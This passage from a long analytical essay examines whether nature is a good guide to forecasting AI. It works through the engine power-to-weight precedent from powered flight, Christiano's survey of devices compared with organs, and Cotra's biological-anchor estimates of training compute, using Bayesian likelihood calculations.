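| Bird muscle, ordinary flight | 20 | 0 |
| Lawrence Hargrave's steam engine | 10.7 | +0.27 |
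| Hiram Maxim's steam engine | 8 | +0.40 |
| Bird muscle, brief bursts when rising | 5 to 6 | +0.52 to +0.60 |

The Wrights' requirement almost exactly equals the figure for bird muscle in ordinary flight. But a bird produces three or four times as much power when it takes off, and the offset from that figure is about −0.6. Both are reasonable references, since an aircraft also has to take off.

The table also shows that two experimental steam engines had surpassed the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle in ordinary flight by 1894, nine years before the Wrights flew. Air Facts Journal puts Maxim's engines at one pound per horsepower, probably excluding the boiler, but the huge machine they drove never made an intentional flight. Samuel Langley's unpiloted steam-powered model, Aerodrome No. 5, flew for about 90 seconds in 1896, so Kokotajlo's timing looks better if the target is sustained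 flight of any kind than if it is piloted flight.

### What a lighter engine makes easier

Kokotajlo explains the match by saying that extra power makes the design problem easier, so inventors need fewer insights. More designs work as power increases, so people are more likely to find one. More power does not necessarily make a bad design work, and Leonardo da Vinci's flying machine would have stayed on the ground even with a hundred times the power. Kokotajlo concludes that someone would eventually have flown even without the Wrights' insights, because engines a hundred times as powerful for their weight would have allowed very crude aircraft.

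A calculation Chanute made in 1894 supports this. Experiments suggested that an aeroplane with fixed wings could hold up about 100 pounds per horsepower. Chanute guessed that the structure and one man would take half of that, leaving 50 pounds per horsepower for the engine and supplies. Flapping wings could also hold up 100 pounds, but they needed a heavier structure and left only 25. Rotating screws, as on a helicopter, held up 45 pounds and left 15. The steam engines of 1890, at 60 pounds per horsepower, were too heavy for all three designs. An engine of 20 pounds per horsepower was light enough for the first two, and Maxim's engine, at 8 pounds, was light enough for all three.

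These figures were for level flight, and Chanute warned that climbing would take more power. His estimate for aeroplanes was optimistic by about 0.4 orders of magnitude compared with what the Wrights decided they needed. The power of bird muscle in ordinary flight was closer to the Wrights' figure, although it wasn't based on how the machine would work.

More power does not make every part of the problem easier. Kokotajlo described a crude aircraft with rotors and a low center of gravity to keep it upright, but later conceded that a low center of gravity does not stabilize such a craft.

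Kokotajlo expects computation to play the role in AI that engine power played in flight. If human-level AI turns out to be hard to build with a network the size of a brain, developers can try one ten times larger and train it ten times longer. They can also use computation to search automatically for better designs. Aircraft designers could not use a stronger engine to search for a better wing, so in this respect extra computation may help AI developers more than extra engine power helped them.

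### Evidence that is equally likely either way

Kokotajlo's second claim concerns a common opposing argument that human-level AI must be far away. People who make this argument point out that the brain is complex, learns from little data and uses little energy, that nobody knows how to give machines these properties, and that evolution took a very long time to produce them.

Kokotajlo answers by imagining that human-level AI needs only a simple neural network ten times the size of a brain, trained for ten times as long. Even then, the brain would look just as it does now. An animal with a brain ten times larger would have to feed it and get it through the birth canal, and one with a childhood ten times longer would have more chances to be eaten. Evolution would therefore favor specialized circuits and instincts that save on size and learning time, even if a big simple brain could do the same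 work. Evolution also tests variations on millions of individuals over millions of generations, so complicated designs are only slightly harder for it to produce. Much of the brain's complexity may serve to make animals pursue survival and reproduction rather than to make them capable.

The likelihood ratio is near 1. Suppose the chance of finding a complex and efficient brain is 0.99 if human-level AI is hard to build and 0.95 if it is easy. The ratio is 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96, which lowers a 50% probability that it is easy to 49%. It would be a mistake to apply that ratio again for every puzzling feature of the brain, because these features all have the same explanation, that evolution produces complicated and economical things. Someone who knows this would hardly be surprised by another such feature under either hypothesis. Applying the ratio for twenty features would wrongly lower the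 50% to 30%.

Birds were similarly misleading evidence. Before the Wrights, people watched buzzards glide for long distances without beating their wings and could not explain it. Aeroplanes then flew without flapping, and used energy far less efficiently than birds.

A feature of the brain can still count as evidence if someone shows that AI needs it and that developers will not be able to supply it soon after they have enough computation. Kokotajlo sketches such an argument about learning from little data. An AI that ran a company or led an army would have few examples to learn from, and the world might change before it had gathered enough. Researchers had also tried for decades to make machines learn as efficiently as people, and larger networks seemed likely to close only part of the gap. Kokotajlo calls this a good argument but is not convinced, partly because someone in 1895 could have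 argued just as plausibly that flight needed a bird's energy efficiency or its control. That reply is weaker than the rest of the case, since it assumes that AI will resemble flight.

Some facts about evolution are not neutral in this way. Insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats evolved flight separately, while human-level intelligence evolved only once. This difference is more likely if intelligence is harder to produce than flight, but we can't infer from it how much harder intelligence is for engineers to produce.

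### What one success is worth

Kokotajlo says the graph proves the optimist "entirely correct" about flight, but calls the precedent weak evidence about AI. These judgments are compatible because a match can be certain in one case and still be weak evidence of how often such matches happen.

To put a number on this, let p be the share of technologies that arrive near parity with their counterpart in nature. Someone with no idea of p might start with a uniform prior, in which every share from 0 to 1 is equally probable. The chance of a hit is p, so after one hit the probability density is proportional to p. It has to integrate to 1, which makes it 2p, and the new mean is

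∫ p × 2p dp = 2/3, with p running from 0 to 1

For h hits in n cases the same reasoning gives (h + 1)/(n + 2), a formula known as Laplace's rule of succession.

A mean of 2/3 gives only limited support to the next near-match, because most of it comes from the prior, whose mean was already 1/2. The range of plausible shares is also still very wide, with a 5% chance that p is below 0.22 and a 5% chance that it is above 0.97. Seven hits in ten cases would give the same mean, 8/12, but cut the standard deviation of p from 0.24 to 0.13. This is a good reason to do the wider survey Kokotajlo asked for, covering attempts to build things with an obvious biological counterpart.

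Someone who starts out skeptical gets a lower figure. If their prior has a mean of 10% and about the weight of ten earlier cases, one hit raises the mean only to 2/11, or 18%. But someone with the same mean might think that either nearly all technologies follow nature or nearly none do. If that prior has the weight of only one earlier case, one hit raises the mean to 55%, because it is strong evidence against "nearly none".

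### Choosing one analogy among several

These calculations treat flight as if someone had picked it before knowing how it would turn out. Kokotajlo did form the hunch before seeing the data, so he didn't find it by searching engine statistics for a variable that fitted. But anyone looking for a precedent for AI can think of several inventions, and flight is one of the most famous successes. Almost everyone who considers it also knows roughly when it happened and that it needed engines.

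Suppose that a hit has a probability of 0.5 if nature is a good guide (H1) and 0.1 if it is not (H0). One case selected in advance gives a likelihood ratio of 5. If someone could have chosen from five independent cases and would have reported any hit, the evidence is only that there was at least one hit among the five:

(1 − 0.5^5)/(1 − 0.9^5) = 0.969/0.410 = 2.4

| Cases to choose from | Likelihood ratio for at least one hit | A 20% prior becomes |
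|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 56% |
| 2 | 3.9 | 50% |
| 5 | 2.4 | 37% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 28% |
| 20 | 1.1 | 22% |

With twenty cases to choose from, at least one hit is almost certain under H1 and 88% likely under H0, so a report of one hit is very weak evidence for H1 over H0.

The ratio of 2.4 applies when nobody knows how the other four cases turned out. If all four were misses, the likelihood ratio for exactly one hit in five is 0.48, so the complete record counts against H1 even though it includes the success of powered flight. Fusion power might be one such miss, since experimental reactors passed the temperature of the Sun's core long ago without leading to a power station. It is a doubtful example, though, because the Sun's core releases very little power for its weight and a useful reactor has to release far more.

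A probability of 0.1 under H0 also requires a strict definition of a hit. An engineer in 1890 who had never considered birds might have thought a flying machine needed an engine weighing anywhere from 0.1 to 100 pounds per horsepower, a range of three OOMs. Under a log-uniform prior, a hit then has a probability of 0.1 only if it must fall within 0.15 OOMs of the reference, or a factor of 1.4. The Wrights' requirement is that close to bird muscle in ordinary flight, but not in a burst. If the burst is the right comparison, flight is a miss, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. A looser definition, such as "within an order of magnitude", would count both comparisons as hits, but it covers two thirds of the range, so the likelihood ratio would be only 1.5 even if H1 made such a hit certain.

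### Knowing the key variable in advance

At least two writers treated engine power relative to weight as the key variable decades before the first powered airplane flew, which partly answers the objection that nobody could have known this beforehand. Cayley wrote in *On Aerial Navigation* (1809) that flight required only an engine with more power for its weight than "the animal system of muscles". In *Flying* (1853), a letter to Scientific American, a reader asked naturalists to measure the ratio of power to weight in birds so that inventors could test their plans against it. The reader thought that any machine with a lower ratio was bound to fail.

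Cayley named the right variable but expected flight "soon", 94 years before the Wrights managed it. Cayley proposed a steam engine that would weigh about 160 pounds per horsepower, including fuel and water for an hour. It would do the work of six men for roughly the weight of one, which seemed enough to Cayley, who saw no proof that people were weaker than birds for their weight. Reports that a Viennese watchmaker named Degen had just flown by muscle power left out the balloon that carried most of Degen's weight. Kokotajlo estimates that a fit person's muscles at peak effort produce about a tenth as much power for their weight as a bird's. Cayley's engine was 0.9 OOMs short of Chanute's power-to-weight figure for birds in ordinary flight.

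Others compared materials instead of engines. Scientific American's *Is a Flying Machine a Mechanical Possibility?* (1869) concluded that people would not fly until they discovered materials as strong and light as a goose quill. In 1894 Chanute considered a quill stronger and more elastic than the same weight of steel, and nine years later the Wrights flew in a machine of wood and cloth. If materials count as a second reference, and a miss, the combined likelihood ratio is 5 × 0.56, or 2.8. A forecaster who took both variables equally seriously would therefore have learned less from flight than one who remembers only engines.

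It is harder to be sure of having the right variables for AI than for flight. Kokotajlo suggests that the key variables are the size of the network and the length of its training, but acknowledges not arguing for this or defining "key variable". The precedent of flight should therefore be discounted further, because these may be the wrong variables.

Another objection is that flight had to wait for control and aerodynamics as well as engines. Chanute listed ten problems for inventors to solve, and in *Aeroplanes*, an article from August 1893, he called keeping a machine balanced in the air the most difficult and perhaps the most important. The concluding chapter of 1894 adds that people had been right to consider the engine the hardest problem, but that steam engines now seemed light enough to make a start. Almost all the practical experiments that had failed did so for lack of balance. Air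 Facts Journal recounts that the Wrights turned to engines only after record-setting flights in gliders they could control.

Kokotajlo replies that insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade, because control was easy enough to solve once engines were ready. The historical record only loosely supports this. The Wrights learned control on gliders, so they did not need surplus engine power to make it easier. By Chanute's figures, engines were ready by 1894, but piloted flight took another nine years. Engines and gliders both improved during the 1890s, and we cannot tell from a single case which of them determined the date.

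Nine years is a short delay compared with the time since Cayley's essay, but it would not be short in AI. If training compute keeps growing by 0.7 OOMs a year, it will be 6.3 OOMs past the reference nine years after parity. People who expect AI to follow the precedent of flight therefore need to say whether they mean a similar delay in years or a similar offset in OOMs.

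## Human-made devices compared with organs and leaves

Powered flight is a single case, so it can't show how much the gap between nature and human technology varies. Around 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a rough survey of devices that do the same job as an organ, a leaf or an animal's muscles. For each device he estimated how much worse or better it was than its natural counterpart, usually in terms of energy. Because the devices and their counterparts all already exist, his estimates can serve as a reference distribution.

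The reference quantity here is what nature needs for a given performance, and the target is what the device needs. A positive offset means the device is worse.

| Device | Natural counterpart | What Christiano compared | Offset (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Kidney | Energy use | 3 |
| Artificial heart | Heart | Energy use | 1 to 2 |
| Solar panel | Leaf | Efficiency | −1 |
| V100 (an Nvidia chip for AI) | Brain | FLOP/s per watt | 1 to 2 |
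| Photodetector | Eye | Performance for its power | 3 to 4 |
| Locomotion | Animal movement | Energy use | 2 |
| Solar panel | Plant | Payback period | 4 |
| Chemical energy storage | Liver | Payback period | 2 |
| V100 | Brain | Energy cost of manufacture | 4 |

Christiano concluded that human devices typically need 2 to 3 OOMs more energy or mass than nature for the same performance, and that manufacturing costs differ by a further 2 to 4 OOMs. He had expected larger gaps. Many of the figures are guesses, and no calculation supports the locomotion row. The closest is a note comparing a robot arm that weighs 20 kg and lifts 5 kg with a human arm that weighs 4 kg and lifts 20 kg. The gap there is 1.3 OOMs, but in weight lifted per unit of arm weight, not in energy.

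### The dialysis row in full

A dialysis machine filters the blood of patients whose kidneys have failed. It draws 2 to 3 kW, and a patient needs it for about 10 of the week's 168 hours, or 6% of the time. Christiano puts the average at 170 W. The whole body uses about 80 W, and the kidneys make up about 0.5% of its mass. If they use the same share of its energy, they need 0.4 W, which Christiano rounds to 0.5. The offset is then

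log10(170/0.5) = log10(340) = 2.5

Christiano gives the gap as 2 to 3 OOMs in his notes and as 3 in the table.

The weakest step is the estimate of the kidneys' share of the body's energy. Kidneys work much harder than most tissue and use something like 7% of a resting body's energy, which would be 5.6 W and would reduce the offset to 1.5. But a few hours of dialysis a week do much less filtering than healthy kidneys, so a fair comparison would also raise the machine's figure. The two corrections have opposite effects on the offset, so 2.5 may not be far off. Still, a single row can easily be wrong by an order of magnitude.

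Christiano also compares the energy needed to make the machine with the energy needed to make a kidney. A machine costs about $15,000 and can serve 15 patients, which is $1,000 per patient, enough to buy 20,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) at $0.05 per kWh. For the kidney, Christiano counts the food energy in its fat and protein. A 150-gram kidney at 1.5 kilocalories per gram contains 225 kilocalories, or about 0.26 kWh. The gap is almost 5 orders of magnitude, which Christiano reduces to about 4 because the machine's price includes licensing and the industry has a reputation for inefficiency.

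### Turning the rows into a distribution

The first six rows of the table concern how well a device runs. Their midpoint offsets are 3, 1.5, −1, 1.5, 3.5 and 2 orders of magnitude. The mean is 1.75, a factor of 56, and the standard deviation is 1.6, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean runs from a factor of about 1.5 to about 2,000. Christiano called the gap surprisingly consistent, but this spread seems too wide for that description.

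Six cases don't pin down a mean or a standard deviation very well. A prediction for a seventh device has to allow for this, and the usual formula is

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

where n is the number of cases and s is their standard deviation. The square root allows for error in the mean. The multiplier t allows for error in s, and with six cases it is 2.015 for a 90% prediction, instead of the 1.645 that applies when s is known exactly. This gives

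1.75 ± 2.015 × 1.57 × 1.08 = 1.75 ± 3.42

A new device should therefore fall between 1.7 OOMs better than nature and 5.2 OOMs worse, with 90% probability. Treating the mean and standard deviation as exact would give a range from 0.8 OOMs better to 4.3 OOMs worse, which is about 1.7 OOMs too narrow even if the six cases were a fair sample.

Much of the spread comes from the solar panel. Without it, the mean is 2.3, the standard deviation is 0.9, and the 90% range is 0.2 to 4.4 OOMs worse. Whether a new device has a reasonable chance of beating nature therefore depends on that one row. Christiano's notes describe panels as only "a little bit more efficient" than photosynthesis, but the table lists them as ten times more efficient.

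These numbers can also go into the near-match formula, with m = 1.75, s = 1.6 and L = 20. The likelihood ratio peaks at 5.0 for a device that is 1.75 OOMs worse than nature. It is 2.7 for a device that exactly equals nature, as the Wrights' engine requirement nearly did. An exact match is weaker evidence than a 56-fold shortfall because, under this distribution, we expect devices to be worse than nature.

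### Running cost and manufacturing cost

The offsets in the last three rows of the table are 4, 2 and 4. Their mean is 3.3, about 1.6 OOMs above the mean for running performance, so changing the metric moves the center by one standard deviation.

The choice of metric matters most for solar panels, which have the best offset in the table on one metric and one of the two worst on another. Large solar installations cost about $1 per watt, and $1 buys 20 kWh of energy at $0.05 per kWh. A panel therefore has to run for 20,000 hours, or 4,000 days with five hours of strong sun, to produce as much energy as its price would buy. The fastest-growing water plants double in about half a day. The panel's time is 8,000 times longer, a difference of 3.9 OOMs, even though it uses sunlight more efficiently.

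For energy storage, Christiano compares industrial plants that turn electricity into liquid methane with a liver that turns sugar into fat. The industrial plants would need about 20,000 hours to store as much energy as it took to make them, and the liver would need about 12. The gap is 3.2 orders of magnitude, but the table lists it as 2.

The manufacturing row for the V100 has a similar discrepancy. Christiano assumes that twenty of these chips, at $3,000 each, match a brain. Their total price would buy 1.2 million kWh, while the fat and protein in a brain hold about 2 kWh. This is a gap of 5.8 OOMs, which he reduces to about 5 in his notes and 4 in the table. With the figures from the notes, the three rows average 4.0 instead of 3.3.

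The gap is wider for manufacturing cost alone. Christiano's notes give about 4 orders of magnitude for dialysis machines, 5 for chips, and 6 each for solar panels and phone cameras. The average is 5.25, which is 3.5 more than the average for running performance.

These are also the least reliable figures. A device's price includes wages, profits and research, while the organ's cost covers little more than its ingredients. Christiano thought that converting prices to energy might exaggerate nature's advantage by up to an OOM. His estimate for leaves also failed a check. If leaves took as little energy to grow as he had estimated, a plant should recover the energy used to grow it in about a minute. The fastest plants actually take half a day, which is nearly three OOMs longer. Part of the manufacturing gap probably comes from a mistake about how much energy it takes to grow living tissue.

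A forecaster applying the survey to AI has to choose one of these metrics. Ajeya Cotra, who used the survey in a 2020 AI forecast, took it to show a gap of roughly 1 to 3 OOMs for energy consumption and 3 to 5 for manufacturing. In a passage that Steven Byrnes quotes in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021), Cotra compares the brain's FLOP/s to an organ's energy consumption, and human-lifetime compute to the energy needed to make the organ. Training produces a finished model much as growth produces an organ, but that similarity is a weak reason to add two OOMs, or about three years of growth in training compute.

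### Problems with the sample

Christiano left out several organs because there was nothing to compare them with. People don't understand many of the liver's functions well enough to copy them. It is hard to define what the intestines do apart from the rest of the body, and the reproductive system seems especially difficult to imitate. Christiano also noticed that a replacement organ 2 OOMs less efficient than the original would often be useless, so few people try to build one. Each of these omissions keeps large offsets out of the comparison. If the three missing organs count as worse than every device in the six running rows, the median rises from 1.75 to 3, however much worse they are.

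The brain may be more like the liver than the kidney. Christiano worried that the functions people can't yet describe might be the hardest that biology performs, and in 2018 nobody could describe how the brain learns.

Some omissions favor nature instead. Christiano intended to cover motors and flight but made only a few notes. By 1894 two steam engines had passed the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle in ordinary flight, so a row for engines would probably have favored human technology, as the solar panel does.

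The V100 row has a different problem, because it assumes an answer to the question a forecaster would use it to inform. The chip delivers 5 × 10^13 FLOP/s for 300 W, and Christiano assumes that the brain performs 10^15 for 20 W. On these figures, the brain does 300 times as much per watt, an offset of 2.5. Christiano subtracts about 1 OOM, partly because the chip calculates more precisely than a brain probably needs to, and partly because 10^15 may be too high. But across Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain, the offset before these adjustments runs from 0.5 to 4.5. Without the row, the mean is still 1.8, but the 90% range widens, running from 2.3 OOMs better to 5.9 worse.

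Christiano also measured devices as they were when he wrote, but a forecaster needs to know how inefficient a technology is when it first becomes useful. His historical notes suggest that the gaps used to be larger. In 2000 a Celeron processor did 5 × 10^8 FLOP/s on 20 W, which is 3.8 OOMs fewer operations per joule than the V100. Christiano guessed that the real improvement was about 3 OOMs. Digital cameras in the early 1990s performed perhaps 1 to 2 OOMs worse than modern ones. Using 4.5 for the chip and 5 for the photodetector raises the mean of the six rows to 2.5 and the standard deviation to 2.2. Even that is probably too low, since computers had been useful for about half a century by 2000.

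### Byrnes on counting inefficiency twice

Cotra multiplied human-lifetime compute by a factor centered on 1,000, partly because of the survey, which measures how much worse human-made devices are than organs. Byrnes objects to applying this kind of penalty to an estimate already stated in FLOP. Carlsmith started with neurons and synapses and translated them into FLOP, which are operations on a human-made device. Byrnes argues that this translation already accounts for the inefficiency of human technology, so a further penalty counts it twice.

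Byrnes illustrates the mistake with electricity. Suppose simulating a brain takes 10^15 FLOP/s and computers perform 5 × 10^9 FLOP per joule. The simulation then needs 200 kW, while a brain runs on about 20 W, so the computer is 4 OOMs less efficient. Now suppose someone claims that human-made devices are generally 3 OOMs worse than natural ones. It would be absurd to add 3 to 4 and conclude that the simulation needs 200 MW, because the first calculation already used the efficiency of real computers.

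A commenter pointed out that Byrnes's figure for computers was about 3 orders of magnitude too low. Nvidia's A100 chip can perform over 10^15 simple operations per second on 250 W, which makes it only 1.1 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. Byrnes added a note to the post, and the correction doesn't affect the logic of the example.

Christiano's V100 row supports Byrnes's point. Christiano assumed that the chip and the brain need about the same number of FLOP for the same work, then compared the energy each uses. The resulting offset is in joules per FLOP. Because of that assumption, it can't show that a computer needs more FLOP than a brain.

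Byrnes goes further and argues that the right factor is well below 1. A computer that simulated every neuron would have a factor of 1 by definition, but once programmers understood what the neurons were computing, they could write that computation directly. A laptop can multiply two numbers in nanoseconds, but would take far longer if it had to simulate the transistors of a pocket calculator to do it. Some circuits of perhaps 30 neurons only produce a regular rhythm, which a programmer can replace with a single line of code for a sine wave.

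This conclusion assumes, as Byrnes states at the start, that human intelligence comes from a learning algorithm fundamentally different from today's deep neural networks, that people can understand this algorithm, and that they will eventually discover it. Cotra had largely rejected these assumptions. When a commenter asked why anyone should accept them, Byrnes replied that he was arguing in the post only for what follows from them.

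The double-counting objection is strongest against a penalty for hardware. Carlsmith's 10^15 FLOP/s is an estimate of what would be enough with the right software, which AI developers may not have. If their learning algorithms get less out of each operation or example than the brain does, training will take more FLOP, and a penalty for that is not double counting. Cotra also gave a reason of this kind, which was that many models already needed orders of magnitude more data than a person takes in over a lifetime.

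One commenter on Byrnes's post gives two examples of AI systems that needed more data than people do. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on a few orders of magnitude more words than the billion or so that a person might hear, read or think in a lifetime. DeepMind's programs for Atari games needed about 10^8 frames to play as well as people, which made them roughly three orders of magnitude less data-efficient. The commenter adds that a person who picks up a new game already has years of general experience, and ten years is more than 10^8 seconds, so this earlier experience could account for much of the gap.

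Byrnes would answer that such figures describe deep neural networks, not the brain-like algorithm he has in mind. That leaves a disagreement about which kind of algorithm will reach human level first. But examples like GPT-3 at least provide measurements of learning algorithms, which a comparison between a dialysis machine and a kidney cannot.

### Schneider-Joseph on the missing date

David Schneider-Joseph made a related objection in a 2026 comment, which the blogger Scott Alexander reprinted in *Open Thread 422*. He quotes Cotra's estimate that AI in 2020 was about 2.5 orders of magnitude worse than the brain, give or take one. Cotra based this estimate on reference points such as dialysis machines, solar panels and the V100. Schneider-Joseph observes that most of these had little to do with the machine-learning algorithms of 2020 and would have led to almost the same estimate twenty years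 earlier or later.

Christiano's historical notes support this. With the older figures for chips and cameras, the mean offset was 2.5 OOMs, only 0.75 above the later one. Algorithms improved much faster. Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022), a review of Cotra's forecast, cites a finding that the computation needed to train an image-recognition program to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every sixteen months. At that rate, algorithms would gain 4.5 OOMs in twenty years. Even at the slower rate Cotra assumed, with a halving every two to three years, they would gain 2 to 3 OOMs, so the same offset can't be right for both 2000 and 2020.

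Suppose one person thinks the algorithms of 2020 were 1 OOM worse than the brain and another thinks they were 4 OOMs worse. Both expect a dialysis machine to use 170 W. The likelihood ratio is 1, so by Bayes' rule the machine's power consumption gives neither of them a reason to change their mind.

The missing date matters for Cotra's method because it starts from the state of algorithms in a particular year and then subtracts expected progress. If the starting offset is the typical gap for a mature technology, attaching it to 2020 instead of 2010 or 2030 is arbitrary, and each decade's difference moves the forecast by at least an order of magnitude. Schneider-Joseph adds that the error grows if algorithms improve faster than Cotra assumed. The date would matter less if a forecaster used the survey only to estimate how inefficient a technology is when it first works.

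Alexander asked readers whether everyone had missed this. His reply to Schneider-Joseph was that Cotra had also compared AI systems with animals, which might avoid the problem. In *Biological Anchors*, for example, Cotra found DeepMind's StarCraft-playing program about as impressive as a honeybee, whose brain uses about as much computation. This comparison does depend on the date, because a program from 2000 that used the same amount of computation would presumably have been less impressive. Its weakness is the word "impressive". Alexander asks what a bee and a StarCraft player are supposed to be equally impressive at, and there is no obvious answer. Cotra combined both kinds of evidence into a penalty of one OOM on the FLOP/s needed to run a human-level AI.

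### Why the gap might be the same everywhere

Applying the survey to AI requires a reason to think that the gap between nature and technology is similar across unrelated fields. A commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a post by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, defends this idea but calls it "kind of a crazy argument". The commenter thinks Cotra's method is the best available, but that the support for a constant gap is small and fragile.

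The same commenter sketches a theory that could justify it. Evolution and engineering both search for good designs, and both are probably far from the best possible ones. If so, the quality of their designs might depend mainly on how much each has searched, and much less on whether the design is for a pump or a camera. Engineers at a given date would then trail evolution by about the same distance in every field, as long as the comparison used a quantity that both had been trying to improve.

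As the commenter points out, this implies that progress should be about equally fast across fields, but Christiano's notes suggest that it isn't. The energy efficiency of chips improved by about 1 OOM every five years. The price of solar panels fell by about 2 OOMs between the 1960s and the time of the survey, or roughly 1 OOM every 25 years. Christiano thought that the cost of manufacturing computers had fallen about as fast as their energy use, so the two rates can be compared. Chips therefore went from one of the largest gaps in the table to one of the smaller ones in less than twenty years, so it is hard to treat the gap as constant.

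The commenter's main defense is that people have tried this kind of reasoning on cases where they know the answer, and it "kinda sorta works". A simple test on the six running rows is to leave out each device in turn and predict it from the other five. Five of the six offsets fall inside their 90% ranges, about as many as expected, and the solar panel's falls outside. However, the ranges for the other five devices are 7 to 8 OOMs wide, so a device would have to be extraordinarily good or bad to miss them.

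Another commenter in the same thread doubts that an argument this weak should change anyone's estimate much. If people can find a crazy argument for any date, they are nearly as likely to find one for a wrong date as for the right one. The first commenter replies that someone who starts with almost no information can reasonably update a lot on an argument with even a slight connection to reality.

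A mixture prior can represent both attitudes. Under a log-uniform prior over 20 OOMs, the offset has a 34% chance of lying between 1.7 OOMs better than nature and 5.2 OOMs worse. Someone who fully trusts the survey puts that chance at 90%. Someone who gives the survey 20% weight and the log-uniform prior 80% puts it at 45%.

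## Cotra's biological anchors: from brain estimates to a forecast

Forecasters were using the brain as a reference for AI long before Christiano compared dialysis machines with kidneys. The roboticist Hans Moravec started from the retina, the nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because engineers already had programs that did some of its work, such as detecting edges and motion. In 1998 he estimated that a computer would need about 10^9 instructions per second to match a retina. A brain is roughly 100,000 times as large, so matching it would take about 10^14. He extended the trend in computer prices and predicted that cheap machines would be that fast in the 2020s. An earlier forecast, from 1988, had given 2010 to 2020.

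This method assumes an offset of zero, since the target is whatever the brain does. The usual objection is that a fast computer also needs the right software. Carlsmith (2020) writes in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* that Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who made similar forecasts, both recognized this and gave further arguments. Machine learning also requires compute for training. Carlsmith's example is an image classifier that uses about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train. A forecast based on the compute needed to run that classifier would have underestimated the compute needed to create it by nine OOMs.

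### Uncertainty in the reference

Carlsmith got the range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s for the brain by counting signals between neurons. He also considered Moravec's method, which scales up from a part of the brain that computers can imitate, but he trusted it less because nobody is sure what the visual cortex does or how typical the retina is of the brain.

Another method uses the brain's energy supply. The physical minimum energy for erasing one bit of information is about 3 × 10^−21 joules at body temperature, so a brain running on 20 W can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If every FLOP erases at least one bit, the brain cannot do the equivalent of more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith does not consider this argument conclusive, but it is part of the reason he puts the chance that a computer needs more than 10^21 FLOP/s below 10%.

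The near-match formula treated the reference as exactly known. Suppose instead that the estimate of the reference has an error with a standard deviation of u OOMs, and that this error is independent of the true offset. The variances then add, and the offset that anyone can measure has a standard deviation of

√(s² + u²)

If the range from 10^13 to 10^17 holds 80% of the probability, u is about 1.6. If the true figure has a 10% chance of being above 10^21, a normal curve centered on 10^15 must be much wider, with u at 4.7. The table uses s = 1.5 and L = 20, as before.

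| Uncertainty in the reference, u (OOMs) | Combined standard deviation (OOMs) | Ratio for a match at the center | Ratio for a miss by 4 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 5.3 | 0.15 |
| 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 4.7 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 1.2 |

A perfect match raises a 20% prior to 57% when the reference is exact, but only to 48% when its uncertainty u is 1.6 and to 29% when u is 4.7. A miss by four OOMs is strong evidence against an exact reference, but it counts slightly in favor of a vague one.

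The definition of the reference can matter more than errors in measuring it. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS* lists three estimates by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of the computation needed to emulate a brain. They are 10^18 FLOP/s if simulating the firing of neurons is enough, 10^22 if the simulation must include their electrical behavior in detail, and 10^25 if it must include their chemistry. Sandberg and Bostrom's earliest dates for a $1 million supercomputer that could do this range from 2019 to 2044. Carlsmith's figure is lower than all three because it is for doing the brain's tasks, which may not require copying the brain.

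### Six guesses about training

Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate the computation needed to train a brain-like system as well as to run one. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take, using the methods of 2020, to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra considered six biological reference quantities, or anchors, and gave each a probability of being the right one.

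| Anchor | Quantity behind it | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation by one brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short-horizon neural network | Training a brain-sized model with feedback every 1 second to 17 minutes | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Training a model with one parameter per byte of the human genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium-horizon neural network | As for short horizons, with feedback every 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
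| Long-horizon neural network | As for short horizons, with feedback every 12 days to 32 years | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | Computation by all animal brains since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor predicts | Not specified | 10% |

The lifetime and evolution anchors are total amounts of computation. For evolution, Cotra assumed that a typical ancestor was about as simple as a nematode, a tiny worm whose nervous system might perform 10^4 FLOP/s. With 10^21 such animals alive at any time, their combined rate would be 10^25 FLOP/s. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounded to 10^16 seconds, so the total is 10^41 FLOP.

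The three neural network anchors need more steps. Cotra first estimated F, the FLOP that the model performs in a "subjective second", the time it takes to process as much experience as a person does in a second. The next quantity is P, the number of parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Finally, H is the horizon, roughly how many subjective seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Using a typical scaling rule for how much data a model of a given size needs,

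training FLOP = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

Cotra set F at 10^16 and P at about 3 × 10^14, slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 2 × 10^32 FLOP. Cotra used a probability distribution for each factor instead of a single value, and got a lower median of 10^31.

This formula nearly doubles any error in the brain estimate, measured in OOMs. A model that performs ten times as many FLOP per second also has about ten times as many parameters, so it needs 10^0.8 times as much data. Training FLOP therefore grows as F^1.8, and an error of 1.6 OOMs in the brain estimate becomes 2.9 OOMs in the training estimate. With that value for u, an exact match at the center would give a likelihood ratio of only 2.5.

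Cotra was even less sure of the horizon. OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a game lasts about twenty. But Cotra thought a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution produced that ability by selecting among whole lives, which suggested a horizon of months or years.

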